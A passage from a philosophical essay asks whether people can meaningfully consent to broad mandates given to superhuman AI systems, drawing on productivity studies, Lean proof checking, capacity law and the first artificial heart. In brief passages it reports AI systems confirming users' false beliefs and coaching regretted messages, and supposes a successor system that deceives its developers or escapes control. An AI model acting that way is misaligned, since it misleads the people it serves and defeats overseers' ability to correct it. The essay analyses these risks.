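The staff's impressions of their own work were further from METR's estimate. In informal emoji polls on Slack, they said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Earlier in the year, METR (2026) had criticized a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and had noted how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. The polls and METR's estimate also measure different things. A researcher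 may set up an experiment in an hour instead of a day but still wait just as long for the training run, and the experiment may fail.

METR's conclusions also surprised experts on AI progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Mowshowitz was not surprised, because OpenAI and Anthropic had both been saying that AI progress was accelerating. If he is right, the acceleration was foreseeable, and the experts were wrong to discount what the developers told them.

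Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the evidence could help other developers go faster. A principal who wanted to know how quickly Anthropic's systems were changing would therefore have to trust METR's account.

### Developers who misjudged their own speed

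The clearest evidence on how people judge AI's effects on themselves comes from a randomized trial. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, such as bug fixes and new features, which took an average of about two hours each. Before each task, they predicted how long it would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly allowed or forbade AI for that task. When AI was allowed, the programmers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude models from early 2025.

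The programmers expected AI to make them faster, and after the study they still thought it had, but it had slowed them down. The researchers had also asked specialists in economics and machine learning to predict the result.

| Who judged | Change in completion time with AI |
|---|---|
| Economics experts, in advance | 39% shorter |
| Machine learning experts, in advance | 38% shorter |
| The programmers, in advance | 24% shorter |
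| The programmers, afterwards | 20% shorter |
| Measured result | 19% longer |

For a task that would take an hour without AI, the programmers expected to need about 46 minutes with it. They later believed they had needed 48, but the measured effect implies about 71.

Experience during the study corrected only a small part of the participants' error, even though the measured times came from their own reports of how long each task had taken. They could have added up these times, but they had been asked about the overall effect, and a person doing one task at a time never sees how long the same task would have taken the other way.

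The machine learning specialists, some of whom worked at leading AI laboratories, predicted no better than the economists, and both groups did worse than the programmers. In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, AI specialists had underestimated what AI would be able to do. Here they overestimated how much it would help. Knowing about AI seems to have helped people predict benchmark scores, but not what would happen when a skilled person used AI in a large project she already knew well. The programmers were closest to the work and the least wrong, which partly supports Jonas, but only if the people who understand most are those whose work is at stake rather than those who know the technology.

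Becker and colleagues do not claim that AI slows programmers down in general. Their sample was small, all 16 programmers knew their projects very well, and fewer than half had used Cursor before. The models they tested are also long out of date. In a follow-up experiment, with results up to early 2026, more and more programmers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI. The pay had also fallen from $150 to $50 an hour, and people who ran several AI agents at once could not reliably say how long each task took. The researchers thought that programmers were probably gaining more from AI than a year earlier, but that their data were only weak evidence of how much. A programmer who says today that AI makes her faster may well be right, but the 2025 trial gives a reason to doubt her estimate of how much.

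### Users who approve of what misleads them

It is harder for people to check how AI affects their beliefs and relationships than for programmers to check how long their work takes. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. AI models read and classified the conversations so that the researchers did not have to see private text. On a test set, more than 95 percent of the models' ratings were within one severity level of a human's.

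The researchers looked for conversations that could disempower a user in one of three ways: by giving her false beliefs, replacing her moral judgments with the AI's, or leading her to hand over actions that ought to express her own values. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which the AI might seriously distort a user's beliefs, made up 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate and severe cases together made up about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1 percent of those about software.

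Some of these users gave the AI small mandates. They asked it what to say to a partner, sent the message word for word and came back for the next instruction. Sharma and colleagues consider this disempowering only if the user ends up with false beliefs, or with judgments or actions that do not fit her values. They do not regard it as harmful in itself, since people sensibly defer to doctors and other experts.

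A much smaller share of conversations showed signs that this had actually happened. Users adopted false beliefs in about 0.048 percent and acted against their own values in 0.018 percent. In one group of about fifty cases, people had sent romantic interests, family members or former partners messages that the AI had drafted or coached them to write. Many regretted it at once, saying things like "it wasn't me". In another group of about fifty, users had come to believe conspiracy theories and similar distortions that the AI had confirmed. Some had ended relationships or lost money as a result, and most continued to hold the beliefs.

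The researchers then looked at a separate collection of more than half a million conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, and to those with signs that they had adopted a false belief. They gave a thumbs up much less often than average when they had acted against their own values.

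This pattern probably arises because a woman who sends a message that does not sound like her may see her partner's reaction the same evening, whereas someone who has accepted a false belief judges the conversation by that belief, so the conversation seems helpful. The business owner could be in the same position as the person with the false belief if she learned how her firm was doing mainly from the system that ran it.

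However, the ratings are not forecasts, because nobody asked these users beforehand what a conversation would do to them. Each rating applies to a whole conversation, and the researchers could not see how the same person would have rated a less harmful answer. People who leave ratings may also differ from those who do not. Sharma and colleagues looked at single conversations and would have missed anyone whose regret came a month later, so they consider their figures for actual harm a lower bound.

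### Predicting one's own feelings

Even a principal who correctly foresaw the results of her mandate might misjudge how she would feel about them. Psychologists call predicting one's own future feelings affective forecasting. In a 1998 study, Daniel Gilbert, Timothy Wilson and colleagues asked assistant professors how happy they would be in the years after winning or losing tenure, a permanent university post. The professors expected the decision to affect their happiness for years. But former assistant professors who had been denied tenure within the previous five years were not significantly less happy than those who had received it.

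Jason Riis and colleagues found something similar in medicine in a 2005 study. For a week, they used handheld computers to ask 49 patients on kidney dialysis and 49 healthy people about their mood at random moments. The patients had adapted to dialysis and reported much the same moods as the healthy people, who had expected life on dialysis to be far worse.

Psychologists disagree about how large these errors are. Linda Levine and colleagues argued in 2012 that part of the effect comes from how researchers ask the questions. People first predict how they will feel *about* an event, but researchers later ask how they feel in general, when they may not be thinking of the event. When the two questions match, the predictions look considerably more accurate. People also usually know whether an event will make them feel good or bad, and their mistakes are mostly about how strongly and for how long.

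These findings mainly concern the imagination reading, and people cite them as one reason for a lower standard. They matter less to the anticipation reading, because the owner may overestimate how miserable bankruptcy would make her and still be right that she could go bankrupt.

A good way to reduce the error is to ask someone who has already had the experience. In a 2009 experiment, Gilbert and colleagues asked women to predict how much they would enjoy a short date with a particular man. Those who knew only how much another woman had enjoyed her date with him predicted much better than those who had seen his photograph and profile. A patient facing an amputation can likewise talk to someone who has had one, and the owner can talk to people who sold or lost their firms. The director can't consult anyone who has lived with the successor he is about to authorize, because it does not exist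 yet.

### When an error shows inability

As in *Starson*, failing to appreciate something does not prove that a person is unable to appreciate it. The programmers could have corrected their mistake by adding up their own times. Anthropic could have fixed its public report by including one more sentence from the private one. Forecasters who underestimated AI in 2022 could raise their estimates once they saw the results. Better information would have helped in each case, so these cases do not amount to universal failure.

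Most of these corrections came after the event, though, and a principal has to appreciate her mandate before she gives it. The record of earlier mandates can help her only if the next system is similar enough to those before it. The next owner could learn a lot from a hundred firms that the same system had run for five years. She would learn less if the developer had since replaced that system with a far more capable one. On METR's figures, one year now brings about as much change at Anthropic as two years did before.

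People who misjudge a tool they use for two-hour tasks may be even worse at predicting the methods of a superhuman system with a five-year mandate. But if they knew the system's goals, they might predict its results better than they can with today's systems, because a more capable system might reach its goals more reliably.

The records therefore cannot settle whether anyone could appreciate a broad mandate to a superhuman system. They also have no bearing on the strength of Yampolskiy's proof that nobody can predict all of a superintelligence's decisions. But they make it unsafe to assume that a developer who understands the technology therefore appreciates a mandate. The machine learning experts in the 2025 trial understood the technology better than almost anyone, and they were wrong even about the direction of its effect.

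## Grasping the goal of a mandate without grasping the actions

A person might appreciate a mandate to a system whose actions she cannot follow if she only has to grasp the result she asked for. The business owner cannot say which suppliers her system will drop or which loans it will take out, but she may know that it is working to secure her retirement and that it is very good at this kind of work. On the anticipation reading, she has to foresee where the mandate will leave her, and the steps matter only if they change that outcome. Patients already consent to operations this way, without understanding each step. If a principal can do the same, the claim that no one can appreciate these mandates is false.

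### Knowing the outcome but not the moves

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher and writer on AI safety, explained the idea behind this proposal in two blog posts in October 2008. In *Belief in Intelligence*, on Read the Sequences, he imagines the chess champion Garry Kasparov playing a weaker grandmaster, Mr. G. Yudkowsky does not play well enough to tell how their moves would differ, so for either man he would guess whatever move looked best to him. Yet he expects Kasparov to win. His belief that Kasparov is the better player is a prediction about how the game will end.

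He also imagines a friend driving him to the airport through a city he does not know. He can predict that they will arrive without being able to predict the turns. That prediction requires him to know that his friend wants him to catch his flight, plans well enough to get him there and knows the city.

Even Yampolskiy accepts this and quotes the other post, "Expected Creative Surprises", on the "weird balance between the unpredictability of actions and the predictability of outcomes".

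When people consider a sufficiently intelligent program, they become less sure what it will do and more sure how things will end. The online encyclopedia Arbital calls this *Vingean uncertainty*, after Vernor Vinge, a science fiction writer whose editor told him that nobody could write a story about a superhumanly intelligent character.

Arbital illustrates this with the chess computer Deep Blue. Suppose its opponent writes down, before each of Deep Blue's moves, how likely she thinks it is to play each legal move. A second program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random using her probabilities. On any given turn she assigns the same probabilities to both programs' moves, but she expects to lose to Deep Blue and to do much better against RandomBlue. Her forecast of the result must therefore come from knowing that Deep Blue chooses moves because they lead to wins, rather than from her forecasts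 of the moves.

She should also react in opposite ways to surprising moves from the two programs. If Deep Blue makes a move she thought unlikely, it has probably found something she missed, and she is in more trouble than she believed. If RandomBlue makes one, it has probably blundered. Likewise, if the owner's system suddenly sells a profitable division, the sale is probably good news provided the system is competently pursuing her goal, but the owner cannot tell from the sale alone whether it is.

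### A rating lead in numbers

Chess ratings show how confident a spectator can be. In the Elo rating system, a player whose rating is *d* points higher than her opponent's has an expected score of

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. With a lead of 800 points, the exponent is −2, so E = 1/1.01, or about 0.99.

| Rating lead | Expected score per game |
|---|---|
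| 0 | 0.50 |
| 200 | 0.76 |
| 400 | 0.91 |
| 800 | 0.99 |

The formula contains nothing about openings or tactics. White has 20 legal first moves, and a spectator who knows nothing about how the stronger player opens might give each a 5 percent probability. She can still expect that player to score 99 points in a hundred games.

Yampolskiy's rule of thumb that surprise grows with the gap in intelligence is therefore true of the moves but not of the result, which is hardest to predict when the gap is small. Deep Blue beat Kasparov by 3.5 to 2.5 in 1997, according to *Chess and Informatics*. If that score reflected their true strengths, Deep Blue was only about 58 Elo points stronger.

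The owner is in a worse position than the spectator. Ratings come from many earlier games under the same rules, and she has no such record for her system. A rating lead also depends on the opponent, so if her competitors use equally capable systems, she has no lead over them, no matter how far all these systems surpass humans.

Skill has little effect on some outcomes. AI Impacts, a research group, makes this point about chaotic processes, in which a small initial uncertainty makes some later events unpredictable for any intelligence. If a firm's value in five years depends partly on such processes, even the best AI manager cannot guarantee the owner a particular figure, although it might give her good odds of reaching one.

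### What else the principal needs

A principal who wants to rely on her grasp of the goal therefore needs more than a capable system. Four further conditions have to hold:

- She knows the goal. A spectator who did not know whether a program was playing to win or to lose could not predict the result.
- The system pursues that goal, and not another one that merely led to the same behavior in tests.
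- She, or someone she trusts, can recognize success without taking the system's word for it.
- The goal covers everything she cares about that the system could affect.

The last condition is easy to overlook because people usually meet it for one another without discussion. Yudkowsky's friend will not run over a cyclist to save time, even if nobody tells him not to. Yampolskiy points out that infinitely many paths lead to any desirable state of the world, and he thinks the great majority are unsafe or otherwise undesirable.

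A chess novice cannot imagine everything a strong program might do on the board, but she knows that it will not reach out and upset the board, as Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* puts it. The rules let the program affect only the game, and all she has at stake is who wins.

### A mandate that meets the conditions

In August 2026 Anthropic gave a team of Claude agents a mandate that very nearly meets all four conditions. The agents had to write out a complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995.

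People wrote only one line of Lean, the statement of the theorem, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*. Over eleven days, AI agents wrote about 13 million more lines, proving 29,511 theorems on the way to the final one. Tianyi Peng, the researcher who began the project, wanted to see whether Claude could make progress on the problem, and the result went further than he expected, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*.

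The agents could not predict the course of their own work either. On the morning of the fifth day, they estimated in their shared plan that the rest of one major step would take one to three weeks, but they finished it that evening. On the tenth day, a step they had expected to take weeks took two hours and sixteen minutes. They also made mistakes. On the last day, one agent approved a false lemma before another found a counterexample.

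None of this mattered to the result, because anyone with a large enough computer could check the finished proof. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who leads a human project to formalize the theorem, compiled the code himself. He reports in *FLT* (2026), on his blog Xena, that it passed the standard comparison tool, which confirms that the code proves the intended statement. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, he also checked for cheating by having an agent list every line that was neither a definition nor a proof. He inspected the roughly 100 lines it found and concluded that a hack was extremely unlikely.

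Because the check was so strict, Peng did not have to be sure that the agents would pursue his goal. If they had been careless or dishonest, Lean would very probably have rejected their work and he could have thrown it away, losing eleven days and perhaps $300,000 worth of computing at the list prices The Next Web used. He could not know in advance whether the agents would succeed, but he could foresee what either outcome would mean for him.

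Mathematicians already knew this theorem was true, and Buzzard says they learned essentially nothing new about mathematics from the work. But the same kind of check also works when nobody knows the answer. In September, 10,000 OpenAI agents showed that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can "blow up". Quanta Magazine reports that a check in Lean gave mathematicians confidence in the result.

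A check is useful only if it tests the right statement. In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), also on Xena, Buzzard gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks correct but is false because it allows a, b and c to be zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This error would soon be noticed, because a false statement has no valid proof. A statement that is true but weaker than the intended one is more dangerous, because Lean can accept a proof of it. Buzzard found that for about 38 of the 290 theorems that OpenAI released with Lean code in October, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but a reader who knew only that Lean had accepted the code could easily have assumed so.

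The checker can also be faulty, as Trail of Bits showed in *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) with a bogus proof that Lean appeared to accept.

Whether a goal covers what the principal cares about also depends on the principal. Peng wanted a complete, checked proof and got one. Buzzard had promised his funder more, including additions to Lean's shared mathematics library and a document to help people explore the modern proof. When Anthropic asked Claude to assess its own work, Claude listed "not readable as mathematics" and "not general" among the drawbacks. About a fifth of the lines in the proof files were copies of material elsewhere in the project. If Buzzard had given the agents the same one-line goal, hoping to get everything he had promised, the same correct proof would have disappointed him.

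### The owner's retirement

The owner's mandate also names a result and leaves the steps open. "Secure" is vague, but she could ask for two million dollars in an account by the end of the fifth year. Her bank could then confirm the sum, so she would not have to rely on the system's report. But she could not tell from the balance what risks the system had taken or what debts and lawsuits it had left behind.

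She also has nothing like Lean to protect her if the system pursues some other goal. Peng could have discarded a bad proof before anyone relied on it. The owner's system acts on her actual firm, so by the time she discovers a failure, the money may be gone.

Her main difficulty is that the goal leaves out other things she would care about. The goal as she stated it would allow the system to reach two million dollars by dismissing a manager who has worked with her for twenty years, or by closing the plant that employs half her town.

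Complete success could also change the owner's role in ways she did not consider. For five years she makes no decisions about the firm, while her contacts move on and her knowledge goes out of date. By the fourth year, her right to end the mandate may be worth little because she can no longer run the business herself. She may retire rich and find that she misses being consulted. Losing to a chess program leaves the rest of a novice's life unchanged, but the owner's mandate covers much of what she does all day.

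She could add conditions, such as keeping the plant open, but these would protect only what she had thought of. She could instead tell the system to do nothing she would object to. That would cover everything, but the system would have to judge what she would object to, and she could not check its judgment about decisions she never heard of. She would come much closer to Peng's position if she authorized the system only to invest a fixed part of her savings, which she could afford to lose.

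The research director faces the same problem on a larger scale, and he has more trouble knowing what goal the successor will pursue. Deep Blue's programmers could be confident that it would try to win because they understood how it searched for moves. The director would need similar grounds for confidence in a system that another AI had designed and trained. Arbital says that people must make such predictions by reasoning "on some more abstract level, somehow", which is not yet a method he could use. He can test how well the successor does research, but the tests will not show everything it will do once deployed.

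### How far this answers the ant objection

In Conitzer's example, ants give humans a mandate without being able to conceive of most human options. The ants do not need the concept of an antifungal treatment to want a living colony, and they can presumably tell a living colony from a dead one. When they allowed only actions they could recognize, a fungus killed many colonies that the humans could have saved. If they had instead required *results* they could recognize, the humans could have used the treatment. The example therefore gives less support than it seems to for the view that a principal needs more than a goal.

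The humans who farmed anteaters were maximizing their satisfaction at killing them, which is not what the ants wanted. A goal of keeping as many ants alive as possible would also have ruled out the farms, even though no ant could conceive of one.

The example of humans who spread through the galaxy to protect ant hills is less of a problem for this view than it seems. The ants get the safety they wanted, and Conitzer allows that some people might find this acceptable. He worries that the ants miss opportunities they would have liked if they had known about them. But a patient who agrees to the best operation available also misses better ones that surgeons have yet to invent, and her consent is still valid. The humans' expansion may be objectionable for other reasons, but those reasons don't bear on appreciation, which concerns one's own situation.

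This answer fails when the principal cannot state the goal. Suppose humans had to work out what ants would want if the ants understood space travel. The ants would have no result to grasp. The answer also fails when the system could cause a harm that the principal would not recognize even afterwards, because she cannot tell whether her goal excludes it.

The owner can at least name most of what could go badly wrong for her. The more likely problem is that the system's reports reassure her and she misses an ordinary harm. An independent accountant could help her catch financial harms, but not every other kind. The answer therefore seems good enough for many business mandates, but not for a mandate to decide what kind of future people should want.

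### Which mandates defeat appreciation

An AI's superhuman ability does not by itself prevent people from appreciating what they authorize. Peng could grasp what he had authorized, even though no human could have written 13 million lines of checked proof in eleven days. The owner would not necessarily be better off with a less capable system. According to Arbital, a system less competent than a human can still be unpredictable if it searches parts of a complex domain that people handle badly. The owner might then be unable to predict either its decisions or their results.

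A principal cannot appreciate what she authorizes if she cannot say what would count as success, if she has no independent way to check for it, or if the system has power over things she values that the goal leaves out. She also cannot appreciate it if she has no good reason to believe that the system pursues her goal, unless she can reject a bad result before it affects her. Omissions from the goal can be more dangerous when the system is more capable, because it has more ways to reach the goal, including ways that damage things she never thought to mention. The owner's mandate has this defect of omission even if her system is completely loyal to her goal.

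## Consenting to what is known to be unknown

The business owner may be able to appreciate her mandate by accepting that she cannot say what her system will do. Suppose the seller tells her that nobody, including its builders, can predict what the system will do with her firm over five years or where that will leave her. If this is true, and she believes it applies to her own firm and retirement, she is not mistaken about her situation.

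The belief reading supports this directly. Mary Northern failed because she would not accept a true statement about her feet, whereas the owner accepts one about her own future. People who sign while privately certain that all will go well fail by this standard, even if they turn out to be right. One of the consent interviews that Kupsch and colleagues reviewed includes a question about whether the patient doubts that the proposed treatment will work. Firm doubt about an established treatment may mean that the patient has lost touch with the facts, but if the treatment is untried, it is more worrying if she has no doubt at all.

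### What the law asks people to foresee

Capacity statutes also limit how much a person has to foresee. Under section 3(4) of England's *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, the information relevant to a decision includes the "reasonably foreseeable consequences" of deciding either way or of not deciding. Section 4 of Ontario's *Health Care Consent Act, 1996*, the statute applied in *Starson*, sets the same limit with the same phrase.

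The English list of relevant information includes foreseeable consequences but is not limited to them, so a court could add the fact that other consequences are unforeseeable. In Ontario, the person has to appreciate only the foreseeable consequences. Neither statute requires anyone to predict consequences that are not reasonably foreseeable.

The owner can still appreciate much of what she authorizes, because whether a consequence is foreseeable depends on how specifically one describes it. She can foresee that a system with the power to sell parts of her firm may sell one she would have kept, even though nobody can foresee that it will sell her packaging division in the third year to settle a lawsuit.

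In *Julius v. Klukach* (2025), the Ontario Superior Court of Justice ruled on how much foresight the statute requires. Julius Ohenhen, a 52-year-old man with schizophrenia, wanted to stop taking an antipsychotic drug that made him drowsy and nauseous. He blamed his old criminal offenses on youth, his doctor blamed them on the illness, and a review board found him incapable largely because he disagreed with his doctor. Justice Akazaki reversed that finding, holding that appreciation means "openness to the possibility of negative outcomes", even if the patient and the doctor disagree about how likely they are. The board had to decide whether Ohenhen could appreciate that his plan might fail, not whether it probably would.

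The judge was persuaded by evidence that Ohenhen meant to reduce the dose gradually, knew that he needed a doctor's help to do it, and said he would go back on the drug if his symptoms returned. The judge conceded that a relapse might take away Ohenhen's ability to change course, but held that capacity depends on what a person can do at the time of the decision. The owner is in a similar position, since she may be unable to run the firm by the time she wants it back.

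The ruling suggests that a person can appreciate a decision without having the right probabilities. But Ohenhen's doctors knew from long experience what might go wrong, so he could be open to the possibility of a particular bad outcome. The first patients to receive a new treatment know much less about what might go wrong.

### The first permanent artificial heart

On December 2, 1982, the surgeon William DeVries and his team at the University of Utah removed the failing heart of Barney Clark, a 61-year-old retired dentist. They replaced it with the Jarvik-7, the first artificial heart meant to be permanent. It depended on an external pump about the size of a small refrigerator.

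Clark had visited the barn where the team kept its research animals and gone home to Seattle to talk to his family, according to Archives West's *Barney B. Clark papers, 1910-1984*. He signed the consent form twice, as the university's review board required. DeVries had already put about 200 artificial hearts into calves. In University of Utah Health's *First Artificial Heart 30 Years Later* (2012), he recalled that the calves had done really well and that he had "absolutely believed" the implant would work.

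Jack Copeland, a transplant surgeon, was less enthusiastic about the animal results in a written statement for a 1986 congressional hearing, printed in the House Committee on Science and Technology's *Status of the Artificial Heart Program* (1986). He wrote that none of the hearts had lasted more than a year in an animal and that all had failed because of clots, infection or worn parts. Nobody could tell Clark what it would be like to live with one, because nobody had done it.

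Clark lived for 112 days after the operation and never left the hospital. He had seizures, a broken heart valve, long periods of confusion and times when he was suicidal, according to History News Network's *Hero or Victim?*. He also had good days, including one when he celebrated his 39th wedding anniversary with his family. DeVries recalls that the review board had defined success as Clark leaving surgery alive, so the operation succeeded by the board's standard.

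Clark had hoped for more than that. According to the description of his papers at Archives West, he mainly wanted a better quality of life and truly believed that the heart would give it to him. If he simply expected this, he had not accepted that nobody knew whether it would, and his surgeon's confidence can't have helped. But he could have hoped for it while accepting that he might be disappointed. A 1982 news broadcast preserved by Retro Report quoted Clark as telling a friend, "If I can do something for mankind, I will." That sounds more like a man who knew he was taking part in an experiment.

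History News Network reports that George Annas, a health lawyer at Boston University, called the form Clark signed "incomplete, internally inconsistent, and confusing". Annas told the House committee that DeVries had repeatedly said his four artificial heart patients, the first of whom was Clark, felt that death was their only alternative. Each had let DeVries know that he didn't care whether he read the form, and had signed mainly because he couldn't get the device otherwise.

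Annas also found that the consent form for DeVries's later patients, in Louisville, did not settle who would decide about the experiment if the patient no longer could. Clark had been confused for months, so losing the ability to decide was a known danger, and a patient who accepted only that the results were "uncertain" would have missed it.

Annas's deeper objection was that consent cannot make an unreasonable experiment acceptable. Before the operation, DeVries had defended the plan by saying, "The key is informed consent." Annas replied that consent is a shield against procedures that patients do not understand or want, and that DeVries was using it as a sword. In Annas's view, the Utah board should have decided for itself whether it was reasonable to offer anyone a heart that would tie him to a machine for life, but it left that question to Clark.

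This criticism would stand even if Clark had understood perfectly how little anyone knew. The columnist William Safire took nearly the opposite view, arguing that a patient has a right to choose to become a guinea pig to avoid death. Annas and Safire could both be right about Clark's ability to decide, since Annas's complaint is mostly about what the board should have offered him.

Clark also had an advantage that most principals would lack. Annas (2025), in *Transplantation and Immortality*, quotes Christiaan Barnard, who performed the first human heart transplant in 1967. A man whom a lion has chased to a riverbank, Barnard wrote, will jump in among the crocodiles, but he "would never accept such odds if there were no lion". Clark knew what would happen to him without the operation, so he could compare an unknown future with a known and very bad one. The owner has a working firm and no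 lion. (A Michigan court took a much stricter view of uncertain results in 1973, when it held that a detained patient could not validly consent to experimental psychosurgery.)

### Choosing to find out

Clark did not know what would happen to him, and could not know what living with the device would be like. The philosopher L. A. Paul examines this second kind of ignorance in *Transformative Experience* (2014). She argues that a person cannot evaluate some experiences beforehand, even with every fact that other people could provide.

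Paul's best-known example is an offer to become a vampire. Friends who have accepted say that they love it, but also that no human can understand what it is like. She calls an experience *epistemically transformative* if it teaches someone something they could learn only by having it, and *personally transformative* if it changes what they care about. In her view, having a first child is often both.

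This creates a problem for the standard theory of rational choice. In that theory, a person lists the possible outcomes of an option, multiplies the probability *p* of each by its value to her, *u*, and adds up the results:

EU = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + p₃u₃ + …

She then picks the option with the highest total. Someone considering becoming a vampire might know the outcomes and their probabilities, but she cannot assign the outcomes values. Her friends' enthusiasm helps only a little, because becoming vampires also changed what they like.

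Paul proposes that people instead make such choices by asking whether they want to discover what the new life is like and who they would become, or would rather keep the life they have. They can answer honestly without knowing how the discovery will turn out. Barnard once handed his second transplant patient, Philip Blaiberg, a jar containing Blaiberg's old heart and asked whether he realized that he was the first man in history who could sit and look at his own dead heart. Nobody could have told Blaiberg beforehand what that would be like, but he could have decided that he wanted to live long enough to find out.

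The philosopher and decision theorist Richard Pettigrew replied to Paul in 2015 that people can treat uncertainty about values like any other uncertainty. A woman who does not know how much she would enjoy motherhood can assign probabilities to enjoying it a lot, a little or not at all, based partly on what mothers like her have reported. This works less well for the first people to undergo something, such as Clark, who had no predecessors, and the next patient, who had only Clark's case to go on.

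Karl Egerton and Helen Capitelli-McMahon argued in the philosophy journal *Synthese* in 2023 that the problem is particularly serious in medicine, because patients are especially likely to face transformative experiences and make these decisions with clinicians who have more power and expertise. They argue that informed consent handles these cases badly because of what it assumes about autonomy, rationality and information. Adding pages to the consent form doesn't help if the patient can learn the missing fact only by living through the operation. The imbalance of power also makes Paul's proposal risky in a clinic, since a surgeon who badly wants to know what will happen may persuade the patient that she wants to know too. An AI developer could persuade a customer in the same way.

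Paul's argument mainly applies to the imagination reading, a standard many ordinary patients fail anyway because people are bad at predicting their own feelings. The owner has a fair idea of what wealth and bankruptcy would be like, but she doesn't know how likely each is. If Conitzer is right about superintelligence, a principal might not know some of the possible outcomes either. Wanting to find out is also a strange reason to risk a pension, and most owners would instead want the money, just as Clark wanted a better life.

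Paul's proposal suits the research director better, because he may want to see what the successor turns out to be. But her proposal is for people choosing how their own lives will go. The director's curiosity gives him a reason to accept a risk to himself, but not to impose it on his neighbors.

### Why a signature is not enough

The main objection is that this view makes appreciation too easy. If acknowledging ignorance is enough, anyone who signs a warning counts as appreciating what they authorize. Almost any adult can read a sentence like "nobody can predict what this system will do" in a few seconds and sincerely agree with it.

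The criterion still excludes some people in ordinary medicine. In *Bruder v. Malka* (2026), an Ontario Superior Court of Justice judge upheld a finding that a patient was incapable of deciding about three classes of psychiatric drugs. Canadian Lawyer reports that his doctor's main reason was that he could not appreciate the consequences of accepting or refusing them. A capacity test is supposed to pass most adults, so the fact that healthy people would pass is no objection by itself. But a test that required only a bare acknowledgment would pass careless people as well as careful ones, including someone who would have signed anything.

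It would also reward bad disclosure. A seller who knows of three defects could mention only "unknown risks", and the buyer would then have less to appreciate. *Case and Commentary* (2007), a discussion case in the American Medical Association's ethics journal, describes a research team that could do something like this. A patient in its artificial heart trial has died after several strokes, and the autopsy has found a clot in the device. The consent protocol does not mention the problem, and the team cannot agree whether to tell the next candidate. If the team told him only that much about the device was unknown, he would believe something true and still be badly misled. Accepting ignorance can therefore count as appreciation only if the people asking for consent have disclosed what they know.

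The best reply to the objection is to require more than an acknowledgment. A principal could show that she appreciates an uncertain mandate by explaining, in her own words:

- what kinds of loss are possible, including the worst she can identify, and that there may be others;
- which of these losses someone could reverse, and until when;
- what she would give up by going ahead, compared with what she would have if she refused.

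Her answers also have to affect her decision. The English statute requires a person to "use or weigh" relevant information, and someone can recite a list of dangers without doing either. An assessor could ask what would have made her refuse, or what she changed in the contract because of the risks. If none of the dangers could have made a difference to what she decided, she has not weighed them.

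Ohenhen would do well on this test, since he could describe the possible failure and what he would do about it. Clark could have passed too, by saying that clots, infection or a mechanical failure might kill him, that he would spend his life attached to a pump, and that he could not have his own heart back. He would have been giving up what little time he had left. He could have named months of confusion as a possibility only if someone had raised it with him.

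Most healthy adults could give such answers after a good briefing, so the test would permanently exclude few people. But a buyer would fail if she thought that canceling the contract would restore her firm, or that a superhuman manager could not lose money. The test would also reveal a vague disclosure, because a buyer who had been told only of "unknown risks" would have little to put on her list.

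The weak point is the phrase "there may be others", which repeats the original warning in a smaller form. Conitzer's ants could have named anteaters and hunger as dangers, but not the anteater farms. A principal can partly solve this problem by keeping more of her life beyond the system's reach, so that the gaps in her list matter less. If the owner let the system invest only savings she could spare, and could not become liable for more, she would know the most money she could lose without having to imagine how.

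### What the owner and the director would have to say

The owner could pass by saying something like this, provided she meant it:

> Nobody can tell me what this system will do with my firm, not even the people selling it. I may retire rich. I may lose the firm, end up in debt, or get sued over something the system did in my name. It may fire people who have worked for me for twenty years, and I may only hear about it afterwards. I can cancel whenever I like, but that won't bring back anything it has sold, and in a few years I may not know how to run what's left. If I say no, I keep a business that earns me a decent living, and I go on working. I've kept my house and half my savings out of its reach, because I couldn't bear to lose those. It could still hurt me in some way I haven't thought of.

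The sentence about the house and savings is the best evidence that she has weighed the risks, because she acted on them. Her lawyer would have to confirm that the protection is real, because a loan guarantee or a lawsuit might still put the house at risk. If it is real, she satisfies the belief reading. She also seems to satisfy the anticipation reading in Ontario's limited form, because she has foreseen the kinds of consequence anyone could reasonably foresee. She still cannot say how likely she is to lose the firm, and a principal who insisted on knowing that would have to wait until other people had tried the system.

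The research director would have to say something harder:

> I'm letting a system I don't fully understand design a successor that neither of us can predict. The successor may be the best researcher we've ever had. It may also deceive us or escape our control, and I could lose my career or my life. We can delete it while it's only on our machines, but we can't undo what it does outside them, and I don't know how much warning we'd get. If I say no, we keep the system we have, and a competitor may get there first. The damage could reach people who have never heard of us, possibly everyone, and I can't name a limit to it. I accept that risk for myself, but I can't accept it for them.

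A director who believed all this would appreciate his situation about as well as anyone in it could. He would have to be careful with his belief about the competitor, which is the nearest thing he has to Barnard's lion. Clark's doctors could see that his heart was failing, but the director is guessing what another company will do, and his own laboratory's decision may influence that company.

He also cannot put anything he cares about safely beyond the successor's reach, as the owner can with her house and savings, so his incomplete list of dangers is much more worrying than hers. On the anticipation reading, he has foreseen little more than that almost anything could happen. Even if that were enough for him to consent validly to the risk he runs himself, it would not give him the right to consent for anyone else.

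## The case for dropping or lowering a criterion that everyone fails

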